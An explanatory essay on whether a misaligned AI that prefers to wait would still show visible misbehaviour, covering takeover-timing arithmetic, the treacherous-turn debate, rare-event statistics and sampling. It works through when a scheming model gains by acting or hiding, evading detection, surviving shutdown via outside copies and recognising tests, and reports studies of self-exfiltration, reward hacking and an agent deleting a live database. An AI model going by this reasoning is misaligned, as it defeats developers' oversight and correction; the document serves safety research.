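# Why visible misbehavior can surface even when a capable AI model prefers restraint

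## Why would a misaligned model wait, and what would count as misbehavior in the meantime?

An AI model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users do not share. A crude misaligned model would act on those aims at once, and people would notice. AI safety researchers worry more about a model that understands that people are watching it and can still change it, and that it would do better to behave well until they can no longer change it. While it waited, it would look just like an aligned model. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a model would hide its aims perfectly until then, or whether people would see some misbehavior first and have time to respond.

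### The basic terms

A model is one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company can load the same weights onto thousands of machines, and each process that uses them is a copy, or instance, of the model. A run is one complete conversation or task, and a copy may handle many runs a day.

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can lead to different runs. A model's policy is the full set of probabilities with which it takes each possible action in each situation, while its typical choice is only the most likely action. If a model leaves a stray password alone in 999 runs out of 1,000 and uses it in the other one, its typical choice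 is good behavior, but its policy still includes misusing the password.

An attempt is an action that goes against the wishes of developers or users and either serves the model's own aim or breaks a clear limit, whether or not it succeeds. Scheming means hiding misaligned aims from developers as a strategy for gaining power later. The part of scheming that matters most here is restraint, in which the model behaves well for now because it expects a better chance later. Words like "aim" and "expect" are shorthand for patterns in the model's behavior, and the argument doesn't depend on whether a model has experiences.

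### The case for waiting

A model that tries to seize control and fails reveals its misalignment, and its developers can then shut it down, retrain it and watch its successors more closely. A later attempt is more likely to succeed, because by then the model may be more capable, hold more permissions and have a longer record of good conduct.

Suppose a misaligned model must choose between acting now and waiting. Let q0 be the chance that an attempt succeeds today, q1 the chance that a later attempt succeeds, and h the risk that developers retrain the model, replace it or discover its misalignment before then. Acting now is worth q0. Waiting is worth (1 − h) × q1, because the later attempt only happens if the model gets that far with its aim intact.

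Suppose q0 = 2% and q1 = 40%. If h is 50%, waiting gives the model a 0.5 × 40% = 20% chance of success, ten times its chance if it acts now. If h is 98%, waiting gives it a 0.02 × 40% = 0.8% chance, so it does better to act now, even though it will almost certainly fail. The two options are equal when h = 1 − q0/q1, which is 95% with these numbers.

A break-even of 95% favors waiting less strongly than it seems to, because h builds up over time. If the rise from 2% to 40% takes a year, a risk of about 22% a month is enough for h to reach 95%. If the rise takes two years, about 12% a month is enough. Whether a model faces risks of that size depends mostly on what counts as losing, and developers do replace models often.

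The break-even also depends only on the ratio of the two chances. A model with a 20% chance of success today that expects a 40% chance later should act now if h is above 50%. A model therefore has less reason to wait as it gets closer to being able to win, and few would have reason to wait long for the last few percentage points. If the chance of success grows smoothly, the best time to act is when its monthly growth rate has fallen to the monthly risk of being too late.

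All this rests on the strong assumption that the model values only full control. An agent weaker than the rest of the world combined can get some of what it wants in other ways, by bargaining, trading, or openly saying that its values differ and asking for something. People with unusual aims mostly do these things and rarely consider trying to conquer the world. A model that benefits from such partial gains has less reason to risk an early attempt at control and less reason to hide its values.

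### What sets the risk of waiting

The largest part of h probably comes from training itself. Developers keep adjusting a model's weights, which may change its aim. Replacing one unintelligible aim with another is a total loss for a model that holds the first, though it makes little difference to people.

Once a model behaves well purely to score well, its scores no longer depend on its ultimate aim, so training neither pushes that aim in any direction nor preserves it. The aim could stay the same, or it could drift as a side effect of other changes. The argument that it would stay the same assumes that the parts of the network that hold the aim are cleanly separated from the parts that earn the score, and nobody has shown that such a separation exists.

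A model might instead deliberately protect its aim by behaving during training in ways that steer the updates to its own weights. This is called gradient hacking, and much of the writing on it concludes that it is extremely difficult. A superhuman system could perhaps do it, or find some other way to keep its values. But for the first attempt at control, what matters is whether the model learns to protect its aim before or after it becomes able to try. If it is able to try before it learns to protect its aim, the first attempt will be hurried and under-prepared.

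Other losses have nothing to do with the model's conduct. The company might drop the model because a rival's system becomes the state of the art, or the board might replace the chief executive with someone who cancels the project. These risks are likely smaller than the risk from training, but a model can do little about them, so they set a minimum for h and limit how long waiting can make sense.

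The remaining part is discovery, which depends on how hard developers look. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* assumes a "naive safety effort", in which companies work hard on safe behavior in everyday situations but take only the most basic steps against a full takeover. The essay uses this assumption as a starting point for discussion and does not defend it as a forecast. In such a company, discovery would add little to h, because a restrained model behaves well enough to pass everyday checks. Testing for hidden motives would raise h and give the model more reason to hurry.

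Replacement is a loss for a model only if its successor has different aims. Suppose the model values a successor's victory at a fraction s of its own, and the whole 98% risk in the second example is a risk of replacement by a model with the same 40% chance of winning. Waiting is then worth 40% × (0.02 + 0.98s), which exceeds the 2% from acting now once s is above about 3%. Even a very slight similarity in aims is therefore enough to favor waiting. This makes the similarity between successive models one of the main things the decision depends on, but nobody knows how a model would judge it. Two aims that are represented similarly in a network's weights might favor very different outcomes.

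A model facing a large shift in its aim might have good reason to act before the shift happens. But if the shift comes in small steps, each step looks tolerable, and halfway through the model already has a different aim and sees little reason to resist the rest. Slow drift could therefore remove the threat of an early attempt without anyone noticing that the threat had existed.

People disagree about how well a real model would weigh acting now against waiting. Some expect that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity will reason soundly about most things, including this choice. Others reply that skill at modeling the world may not carry over to how a system treats its own future versions, since training has never selected for good judgment about that. The second view seems the safer assumption for systems near the threshold. It predicts that some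 models will wait when they should act, while others will act too soon out of overconfidence.

### The classic expectation of no warning

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the outcome of successful waiting its usual name, the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and may cooperate better as it grows more intelligent, but it turns on humans without warning once it is strong enough to prevail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, held a similar view. On this view, a long record of good behavior is very little evidence of alignment, because an aligned model and a patient misaligned one would both produce it. Plans to learn from early failures are then close to useless, and all the safety work has to be done before the turn. *Without specific countermeasures* describes a later version of the turn, in which the model tries to take full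 control once humans have begun to lose it.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave a more specific reason for this expectation in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020). He predicted that most advanced AIs in use at any one time would be much alike. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so most organizations would license or copy an existing one, and the few that trained their own would follow a method already known to work. A warning shot is, roughly, a visible failure short of catastrophe that reveals a danger. Hubinger concluded that a warning shot for deception was unlikely, partly because he expected such similar AIs to defect together or not at all.

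One critic in the discussion under the essay objected that Hubinger had assumed a sudden jump without saying so. For there to be no warning, the critic argued, AIs as a group would have to go straight from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out a coordinated takeover. If the abilities of single systems grow gradually, the group's abilities should too, which leaves room for clumsy early attempts.

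Another participant answered with a distinction that has held up well. There are at least three competences at issue:

- competence at taking over;
- competence at deception;
- competence at knowing whether one could take over now.

A model's abilities to deceive, to judge its own chances and to take over can all grow smoothly. If the first two mature before the third, the model meanwhile hides well and correctly concludes that it would lose. It makes its first attempt when it is likely to win. The same participant compared this to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The mutineers stay quiet until morale is low enough, the captain is unpopular enough and enough of the crew know about the plan. The captain gets no warning, even though these conditions develop gradually.

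The argument depends on the order in which a model develops these abilities. If it learns to deceive late, it hides badly and people catch it. If self-knowledge comes late, the model hides well but attempts a takeover too soon. Nothing guarantees that the abilities develop in the convenient order. Judging its chances of a successful takeover looks especially hard, since the model would have to estimate how people, institutions and other AIs would respond to something that has never happened.

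Even when the order is right, the argument also has a gap, because a model that knows its chances perfectly may still act when they are poor. In the example with h at 98%, the model knows it has a 2% chance and takes it because waiting offers less. Good self-knowledge rules out attempts made by mistake, but not those made in desperation, which mostly fail in view of everyone.

### Five routes to a warning

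The critic listed five ways in which a warning shot for deception could come about:

1. An AI too incompetent for the word "misaligned" to mean much does something bad, and makes it clear that more capable systems built the same way would deceive people.
2. A misaligned but incompetent AI carries out a deceptive plan and gets caught.
3. A competent misaligned AI faces replacement and tries a plan that it knows is unlikely to work.
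4. A human demonstrates convincingly that an AI is misaligned.
5. Another AI demonstrates it.

The critic thought that similarity among AIs made only the last of these less likely, since a system with the same hidden aim has no reason to inform on the others. Hubinger thought it made two more of them less likely. He argued that people would rarely catch an incompetent plotter, because a coordinated defection is harder to bungle, and that a model facing replacement would have little reason to be desperate if its successor was likely to share its aims.

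Hubinger expected shared aims because developers often build the next model by further training the last one, which tends to preserve its aims; because misaligned AIs that help build their successors could shape them; and because even starting afresh with the same training process should produce similar faults. The critic was not persuaded that misaligned aims would match in this way, and expected further training on different tasks to make models' aims diverge. They were disagreeing about s in the earlier arithmetic. Hubinger needs s to be only slightly above zero to rule out misbehavior from desperation, which is a point in his favor. But the model itself must believe that s is above zero, and evidence that two models share an ancestor does not establish that it does.

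Hubinger accepted that likeness made no difference to the demonstration by a human, but he did not regard that demonstration as a warning shot for deception. By then, the two were clearly using "warning shot" to mean different things.

### Three things that "visible misbehavior" can mean

The most dramatic kind of misbehavior is a failed takeover, in which a model tries to seize lasting control but people or luck stop it. A model can also commit smaller deliberate violations, such as embezzling money, copying itself to an outside server or lying about its work, knowing that its users would object. Finally, it can make unstrategic errors, in which it does something that looks bad, or even cunning, without any plan.

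The boat race is the best-known unstrategic error. Developers rewarded a program for scoring points in a racing game, and it learned to circle and collect points without finishing the course. The critic counted this as a minor warning shot about badly chosen rewards, because the evidence could help experts agree, and was also willing to count laboratory findings. Hubinger's standard required a deployed model to cause obvious harm in the real world. He compared the difference between the two standards to the difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and being able to point to Chernobyl. Another participant had at first required deaths or millions of dollars in losses, arguing that a warning shot has to convince people whom the existing evidence has not.

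The critic eventually gave numbers for a range of cases, assuming that AIs capable of deliberately doing that much damage already do a significant amount of work, that nobody has solved the problem in practice, and that AI abilities have grown without sudden jumps.

| Severity | Example | Critic's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: some damage, mostly lost trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its user would disapprove | 95% |
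| Moderate: comparable to things the law punishes | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major: a great deal of damage, huge news | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to seize the world and does not succeed | 20% |

These are one person's guesses, and the critic described the 20% as little more than a refusal to rule out the possibility. But the guesses show where the two sides disagreed. Their views on failed takeovers were close. The critic agreed that the first AI to try might well succeed, though he or she did not think this was very informative about the future. The two sides disagreed more about smaller deliberate violations. Hubinger expected no deployed, deceptive, harmful case by default, while the critic thought such cases nearly certain.

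The critic's best argument was that humans deceive each other constantly, yet no one concludes that a person would wait to lie until able to conquer the world. The reply was that getting caught has consequences. If an AI tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money, the executive will probably take it back and shut the AI down, which would end any larger plan. That reply is fair for a model with a lot to gain by waiting. It is weaker if the model could use the money to survive the shutdown, for example by paying for a copy somewhere out of the company's reach, or if its aim is short-term and the shutdown would come too late to matter.

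The waiting comparison can handle such cases if we add the probability of being caught. Suppose a small violation would raise the model's later chance of success from 40% to 50%, but people catch it with probability c, which reduces that chance to zero. The violation is worth the risk whenever (1 − c) × 50% is more than 40%, which means c is below 20%. A patient model therefore still has reason to commit exactly the violations it expects to get away with, and people will see the ones where it has misjudged c.

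The comparison does not apply to unstrategic errors, since a model that is not pursuing a plan cannot be postponing one. Much of the misbehavior people observe in current systems may be unstrategic. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, attributes the misbehavior of today's models to something like subconscious drives and rules of thumb, along with motivated reasoning, rather than to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. The essay traces the problem mainly to poor incentives in training, where graders have to score work that is hard to check. It still describes the problem as serious, and as ultimately catastrophic if nobody solves it.

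Observers often cannot tell an error from a violation. In one well-known experiment, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball by hovering in front of it. This looks like deceit, but a reward for looking right can produce it without any intention to deceive. Gwern, a writer, drew a general lesson from the odd behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023: a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." A reader quotes the remark in a comment under the essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. People can disagree about whether the same behavior is a warning or a minor bug with an easy patch.

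So the argument for waiting applies most strongly to takeover attempts that might fail, less to small violations, and not at all to errors. Even for takeover attempts, it assumes that the misaligned model is a single agent making one decision. That assumption is wrong in three ways, each of which gives a reason to expect visible attempts. First, companies run the same model millions of times and its choices vary, so an action that is rare in any single run may still occur in some of them. Second, the copies face different circumstances and may fail to coordinate on holding back. Third, weaker or less cautious models operate alongside the strongest one, and each has its own opportunities and reasons to act early.

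## How often does a rare choice appear when a model is run millions of times?

The expected number of attempts depends on the number of runs, N, and the attempt rate, p, which is the probability that a run contains an attempt. In the simplest case, p is the same in every run and no run affects any other.

### The chance of at least one attempt

If each run independently has probability p of containing an attempt, the probability that N runs all contain none is (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one attempt is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

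When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. The answer then depends only on the product Np, which is also the average number of attempts in N runs. With p at one in a million, the numbers are:

| Runs | Average number of attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 700,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |

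An average of one attempt doesn't guarantee one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same figures to point out that a model with a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average. It would still produce none on 37% of days, exactly one on another 37%, and two or more on the rest.

For a 95% chance of no attempt in a billion runs, Np must be about 0.05, so p can be at most about 5 in 100 billion. People already send language models billions of queries a day, so a billion runs is a realistic figure.

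Angell and colleagues also found that a model's rarer answers can be harmful even when its typical answer is not. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that developers had trained to refuse. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always took the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

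These percentages may be somewhat too high, because another model graded the answers and the formula also applies to the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 answers.

### What a clean test can rule out

Developers don't know p in advance, but if they see no attempt in n tests, they can use the same formula to put an upper limit on p. The usual standard is to rule out any p that would have produced at least one attempt more than 95% of the time. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, so p could be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

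After 10,000 tests without an attempt, p could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and at that rate ten million runs would contain about 3,000 attempts. The true rate could be anywhere below that, including zero, because a model that never makes an attempt would produce the same test result.

More testing helps only slowly. To show with the same confidence that a deployment of any size has at most a 5% chance of containing an attempt, developers would need about sixty clean tests for every run. For a billion runs, they would need about 60 billion.

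In practice the limit is looser still, because someone has to notice the attempt among the test results. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) audited about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior could be and still go undetected. They assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

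The resulting limit was 0.00286%, which corresponds to about 20 expected occurrences, compared with 3 under the rule of three. The audit found nothing new, but a kind of misbehavior that occurs at just under that rate would appear about 286 times in ten million conversations.

### When the danger sits in rare contexts

So far we have assumed that p is the same in every run, which is unrealistic. A model summarizing recipes has few reasons or chances to misbehave, while one that finds an administrator's password might have both.

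Suppose that one context in 100,000 has an attempt rate of 10% and all others have a rate of zero. The average rate is again one in a million. A test of 10,000 runs, drawn at random from the same traffic, would contain no attempts 99% of the time. It has about a one-in-ten chance of including a dangerous context, and if it includes one, the model behaves well there nine times out of ten. Ten million runs would include about 100 dangerous contexts and yield about ten attempts.

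If every run draws its context at random, the formula still works with the average rate in place of p, but the best way to allocate test runs depends on how the rate varies between contexts. If p is the same in every context, a tester could run a single prompt ten million times and expect ten attempts. If attempts happen only in a rare context, splitting those ten million runs evenly among 10,000 prompts would find nothing 90% of the time, because the dangerous context probably isn't among the 10,000. A tester who guessed the right context would need only 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an attempt.

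Dangerous contexts may also come in clumps. Suppose each customer uses the model for 1,000 runs, and one customer in 100,000 has a setup that makes all of their runs dangerous. Ten million runs then come from 10,000 customers. There is about a 10% chance that one of them has a dangerous setup, which would lead to roughly a hundred attempts. Otherwise there are none. The average is still ten, but the chance of seeing at least one attempt has fallen from over 99.9% to about 10%. The extreme case is an error that all copies of a model share.

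There is good evidence that rates differ this much between contexts, even ones that look alike to a person. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models that would answer them. They estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had a 5 in a trillion chance of answering one request harmfully. For the most dangerous rewording of that request, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher.

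The lower figure is uncertain, since checking it directly would take hundreds of billions of samples. But when the researchers sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner. The users in these tests asked for harm, so the answers are not attempts by a model to serve its own aims. However, the results show that a tester who has tried one wording knows little about how often another would produce a harmful answer.

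### Forecasting the worst cases from a small test

A tester who runs each query once learns only whether the model misbehaved. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measured each query's elicitation probability, which they defined as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior in question. This is the attempt rate for a single context, and it can be above zero even for a query that has never produced a bad answer.

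Most of the danger usually comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment contains more extreme ones. The highest elicitation probability among 100 queries is typically near the threshold for the top 1%, while among 100,000 queries it is near the threshold for the top 0.001%. The team found that these thresholds rise with the number of queries and that the logarithm of the threshold follows a power law.

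As a made-up example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries puts the top-1% threshold at 10^−4 and the top-0.1% threshold at 10^−2. Making the top fraction ten times smaller has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the top-0.01% threshold is 10^−1, or 10%, and the top-0.001% threshold is 10^−0.5, or about 32%. A developer whose model misbehaves one time in a hundred on the worst test query should then expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one on which the model misbehaves about a third of the time.

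Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one was, fitted a straight line through them, and extended it. They justified this with extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, those values approach one of three standard shapes, one of which, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. They chose the Gumbel by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so it is a working assumption that has to be tested by checking the forecasts.

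They used the line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a deployment, the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance that at least one query produces a bad answer. For N queries with different probabilities, that last chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), which generalizes the formula above. It can be high even when no single query has a high probability.

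The team tested the method on two groups of behaviors. For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute and no sampling. For misaligned actions, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions under each. The questions covered power-seeking, self-preservation (avoiding being taken offline) and self-exfiltration (moving its weights or important information elsewhere). For these questions, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the misaligned option.

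The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores, including the ordinary ones.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned action: worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
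| Same, when no tested prompt had passed 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Misaligned action: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten, so the others were often wrong by a factor of thousands. Larger tests gave better forecasts. When 900 queries were used to predict 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The errors for misaligned actions were very small partly because of the scale used to measure them. If the true probability and the forecast are both between 10% and 100%, the forecast can't be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

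The power-seeking results are the closest evidence here to a direct test of a misaligned model, but they still fall some way short of one. The questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do with real tools. The team also searched for system prompts that made the misaligned option more likely than the aligned one, so the forecasts cover rare contexts, not chance lapses in an ordinary context.

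The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many runs as the test. At that limit, a test of 10,000 runs could be used to forecast behavior over ten million runs, but a billion runs would be 100,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to extend further than they tested, and they may be right, but nobody has checked it against a deployment of that size. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same source, so their method doesn't account for a change in what people ask.

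### Measuring rarer events with fewer runs

Researchers have since mostly tried to measure small probabilities without running the model millions of times. Their main tool is importance sampling. They alter the model so that it misbehaves often, sample from it, and then give each bad answer less weight in proportion to how much the alteration raised its probability. If the altered model writes a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as one thousandth of an appearance.

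Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations and matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) altered the weights instead and estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. On GPT-2, an old and very small model, 128 samples were enough to put 95% of their estimates for the rarest events within a factor of about 16. That count excludes the computation used to train the altered model, but the method still needed far less computation than direct sampling.

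Both methods hold the prompt fixed, so on their own they measure chance lapses and can't find a rare context. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead removed the randomness from the model's answers and varied only the prompts, working step by step toward those that produced extremely long answers. They needed as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's weights, so they could use models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

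The probabilities varied greatly with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as deployment rates. A model's attempt rate is defined only for a specified set of contexts.

Even a correct estimate of p doesn't show what the rare runs look like. Ordinary sampling takes an average of 1/p runs to produce each example. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether any shortcut could produce faithful examples with less computation. They drew 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and searched all one billion for seven simple behaviors, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. They set 21 tasks in which the behavior's rate ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A shortcut had to produce the behavior in at least 10% of its answers, and they scored how well those answers matched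 the variety and plausibility of the genuine ones.

No method used little compute and also produced results close to genuine examples. Instructing the model to misbehave took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs and remained far from the genuine examples. Training the model further on genuine examples kept improving the results, but it took about a million runs to match the instruction method because someone first had to find those examples by ordinary sampling.

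When the models were asked what "get sandbagged" means, the original model's rare profane answer was a clumsy definition with a swearword in it. The instructed model swore at the user, and a model with altered activations wrote gibberish.

Anyone who studies scheming by prompting a model to scheme may therefore see something quite different from the genuine rare case. The benchmark is narrow, with one small model, answers of at most 50 tokens and behaviors that a text search can find. But every method did worse on two more complicated behaviors that needed a model as judge, so the methods are unlikely to do better on harder cases.

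Xun and colleagues also excluded methods that need a score for how close an answer comes to the behavior, because most real misbehavior has no such score. For example, an agent either tries to break into a website or doesn't. Yang and colleagues' method relies on that kind of signal, so its success at rates of one in a billion may not carry over to attempts like these.

Researchers have checked few of these estimates against real use. In the best check, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply, and predicted how often it would misbehave after release. Most predictions came within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases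 per 100,000 replies and found 35.2.

Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real environment, which OpenAI can probably reduce. Still, over ten million replies, the error is the difference between 170 cases and 3,520, for a behavior the researchers already knew about.

### Could p be zero, or too small to matter?

The formula converts an attempt rate, p, into an expected number of attempts. It gives no reason to think that p is large, and p has to be estimated from other evidence. A billion runs a day for a century is fewer than 4 × 10^13 runs, so someone who believes that p is 10^−20 can accept all the arithmetic above and still expect never to see an attempt.

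A probability of zero is hard to guarantee. A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so any sequence of tokens could appear unless the software discards unlikely tokens before picking one, as it often does. Yang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that alignment training may leave small probabilities of failure. But a probability above zero can be extremely small. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, so a particular harmful command could have a positive probability and still never appear.

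Training gives a slightly better reason to doubt that p is astronomically small. Suppose developers train a model on ten million tasks and penalize every attempt they see. If the model makes an attempt once in a billion tasks, there is a 99% chance that it makes none during training, which leaves nothing to penalize. Training could still push p lower, because rewarding good behavior makes the alternatives less likely, but developers could not directly check whether p had fallen.

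Someone who expects no visible misbehavior can also point out that most runs offer a model nothing worth attempting. If only one run in 100,000 gives it a real opportunity, a billion runs contain 10,000 opportunities. For a 95% chance of no attempt, the model's chance of acting on each opportunity can be no higher than about 5 in a million. That still takes great reliability, but far less than the 5 in 100 billion required if every run offered an opportunity.

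The bigger problem is that the forecasts are based on behaviors that need no plan. Models answered harmful requests, swore, faked web searches and picked options in a quiz. If a model is waiting for a good opportunity, its attempt rate could jump from zero to nearly one in the first context where it expects to succeed. A line through the ten highest values in a test would be nearly flat and would not predict the jump. The forecast could also be too high if a model is careless about small violations but holds back when the stakes are large.

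Such a model could also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort runs into tests and real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the runs from traditional tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. If a model with that ability never attempted the behavior in tests but sometimes did in real use, no extrapolation from the tests could predict its rate in real use.

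Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. But old conversations can't contain the opportunities a patient model would be waiting for, which arise only when a new model gets new permissions.

A model that chooses when to act can still choose wrongly, so p isn't zero. If it wrongly concludes once in ten million runs that the time is right to act, a billion runs will contain about 100 attempts, assuming each copy makes its mistakes independently. Nobody has measured how often a capable model would misjudge its chances this way. That rate depends partly on whether a random token can change what the model decides or only how it words the decision.

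## Does random sampling change what a model does, or only how it words it?

Random sampling affects the attempt rate only at forks, the points in a run where the possible next tokens lead to different actions, such as reporting a stray password or trying it. Often, sampling changes only the wording. A model might report the password by writing "I'll report this", "I'll flag this" or "I'll tell the owner", and the owner gets the same warning each time.

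### How the software picks a token

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T), where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1.

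Suppose a model has just written "I found an administrator password, and I will", and only four words can come next:

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| report | 99.3% | 90% | 67% |
| ignore | 0.6% | 7% | 19% |
| ask | 0.1% | 2.9% | 12% |
| use | 1 in 816,000 | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The same model is about 18,000 times as likely to write "use" at the highest of these temperatures as at the lowest. An attempt rate therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

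Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At a temperature of 1, top-k with k = 3 removes "use". Top-p with p = 95% removes both "ask" and "use", because "report" and "ignore" already add up to 97%. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

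A cut-off can make a rare token impossible and still allow a rare run. If a path to an attempt has ten forks and the model takes the necessary branch at each one 25% of the time, the whole path has a probability of about one in a million, even though every token on it is common enough to pass the cut-off. An unusual but permitted word earlier in the run can also change the context so much that "use" becomes the most likely next word. A cut-off rules out an attempt only if it removes at least one token from every route to that attempt, and there are far too many routes for anyone to check.

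Even at a temperature of zero, runs differ because copies rarely receive exactly the same input.

Angell and colleagues found harmful answers by repeated sampling, which shows that random sampling can change the substance of an answer. But their models only had to refuse or comply in a single reply, while an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) makes many choices in a row.

### How a small difference grows

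An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the context for the next choice. A random difference at one step therefore changes the context for every later step.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported accidents with AI agents as offline tests. In one of these accidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software firm Replit deleted a company's live database. In the test, a user asks for a bug fix, and a README file mentions that the program's tests share a database with the live site. Running those tests wipes 1,206 live records. An agent that happens to open the README first has that fact in its context before it decides whether to run the tests, while one that runs them first deletes the records without having seen it.

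Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and every later token depends on that text. If sampling happens to produce the sentence "The ban on changes probably doesn't cover tests", the model may treat it as settled for the rest of the run.

If each step of a run has a 1% chance of sending it in a meaningfully different direction, about 55% of runs will have changed direction at least once after 80 steps. Runs that take different directions can still end with the same result, though.

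### Longer runs and larger models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error changes from one attempt to the next. They generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. They called the share due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model with no consistent error.

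They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error due to variance. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly less consistent, though about equally accurate.

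Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it, though they did not test this explanation. When they averaged several answers to each question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because some of them, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Part of the variation came from the prompts, since each multiple-choice attempt included a different random set of worked examples. For open-ended safety questions, the team compared numerical summaries of the answers' text, which can differ even if only the wording changes. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample, but we can't infer from that alone how often it would have acted differently.

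Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The team also trained small models of several sizes to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to move toward it steadily.

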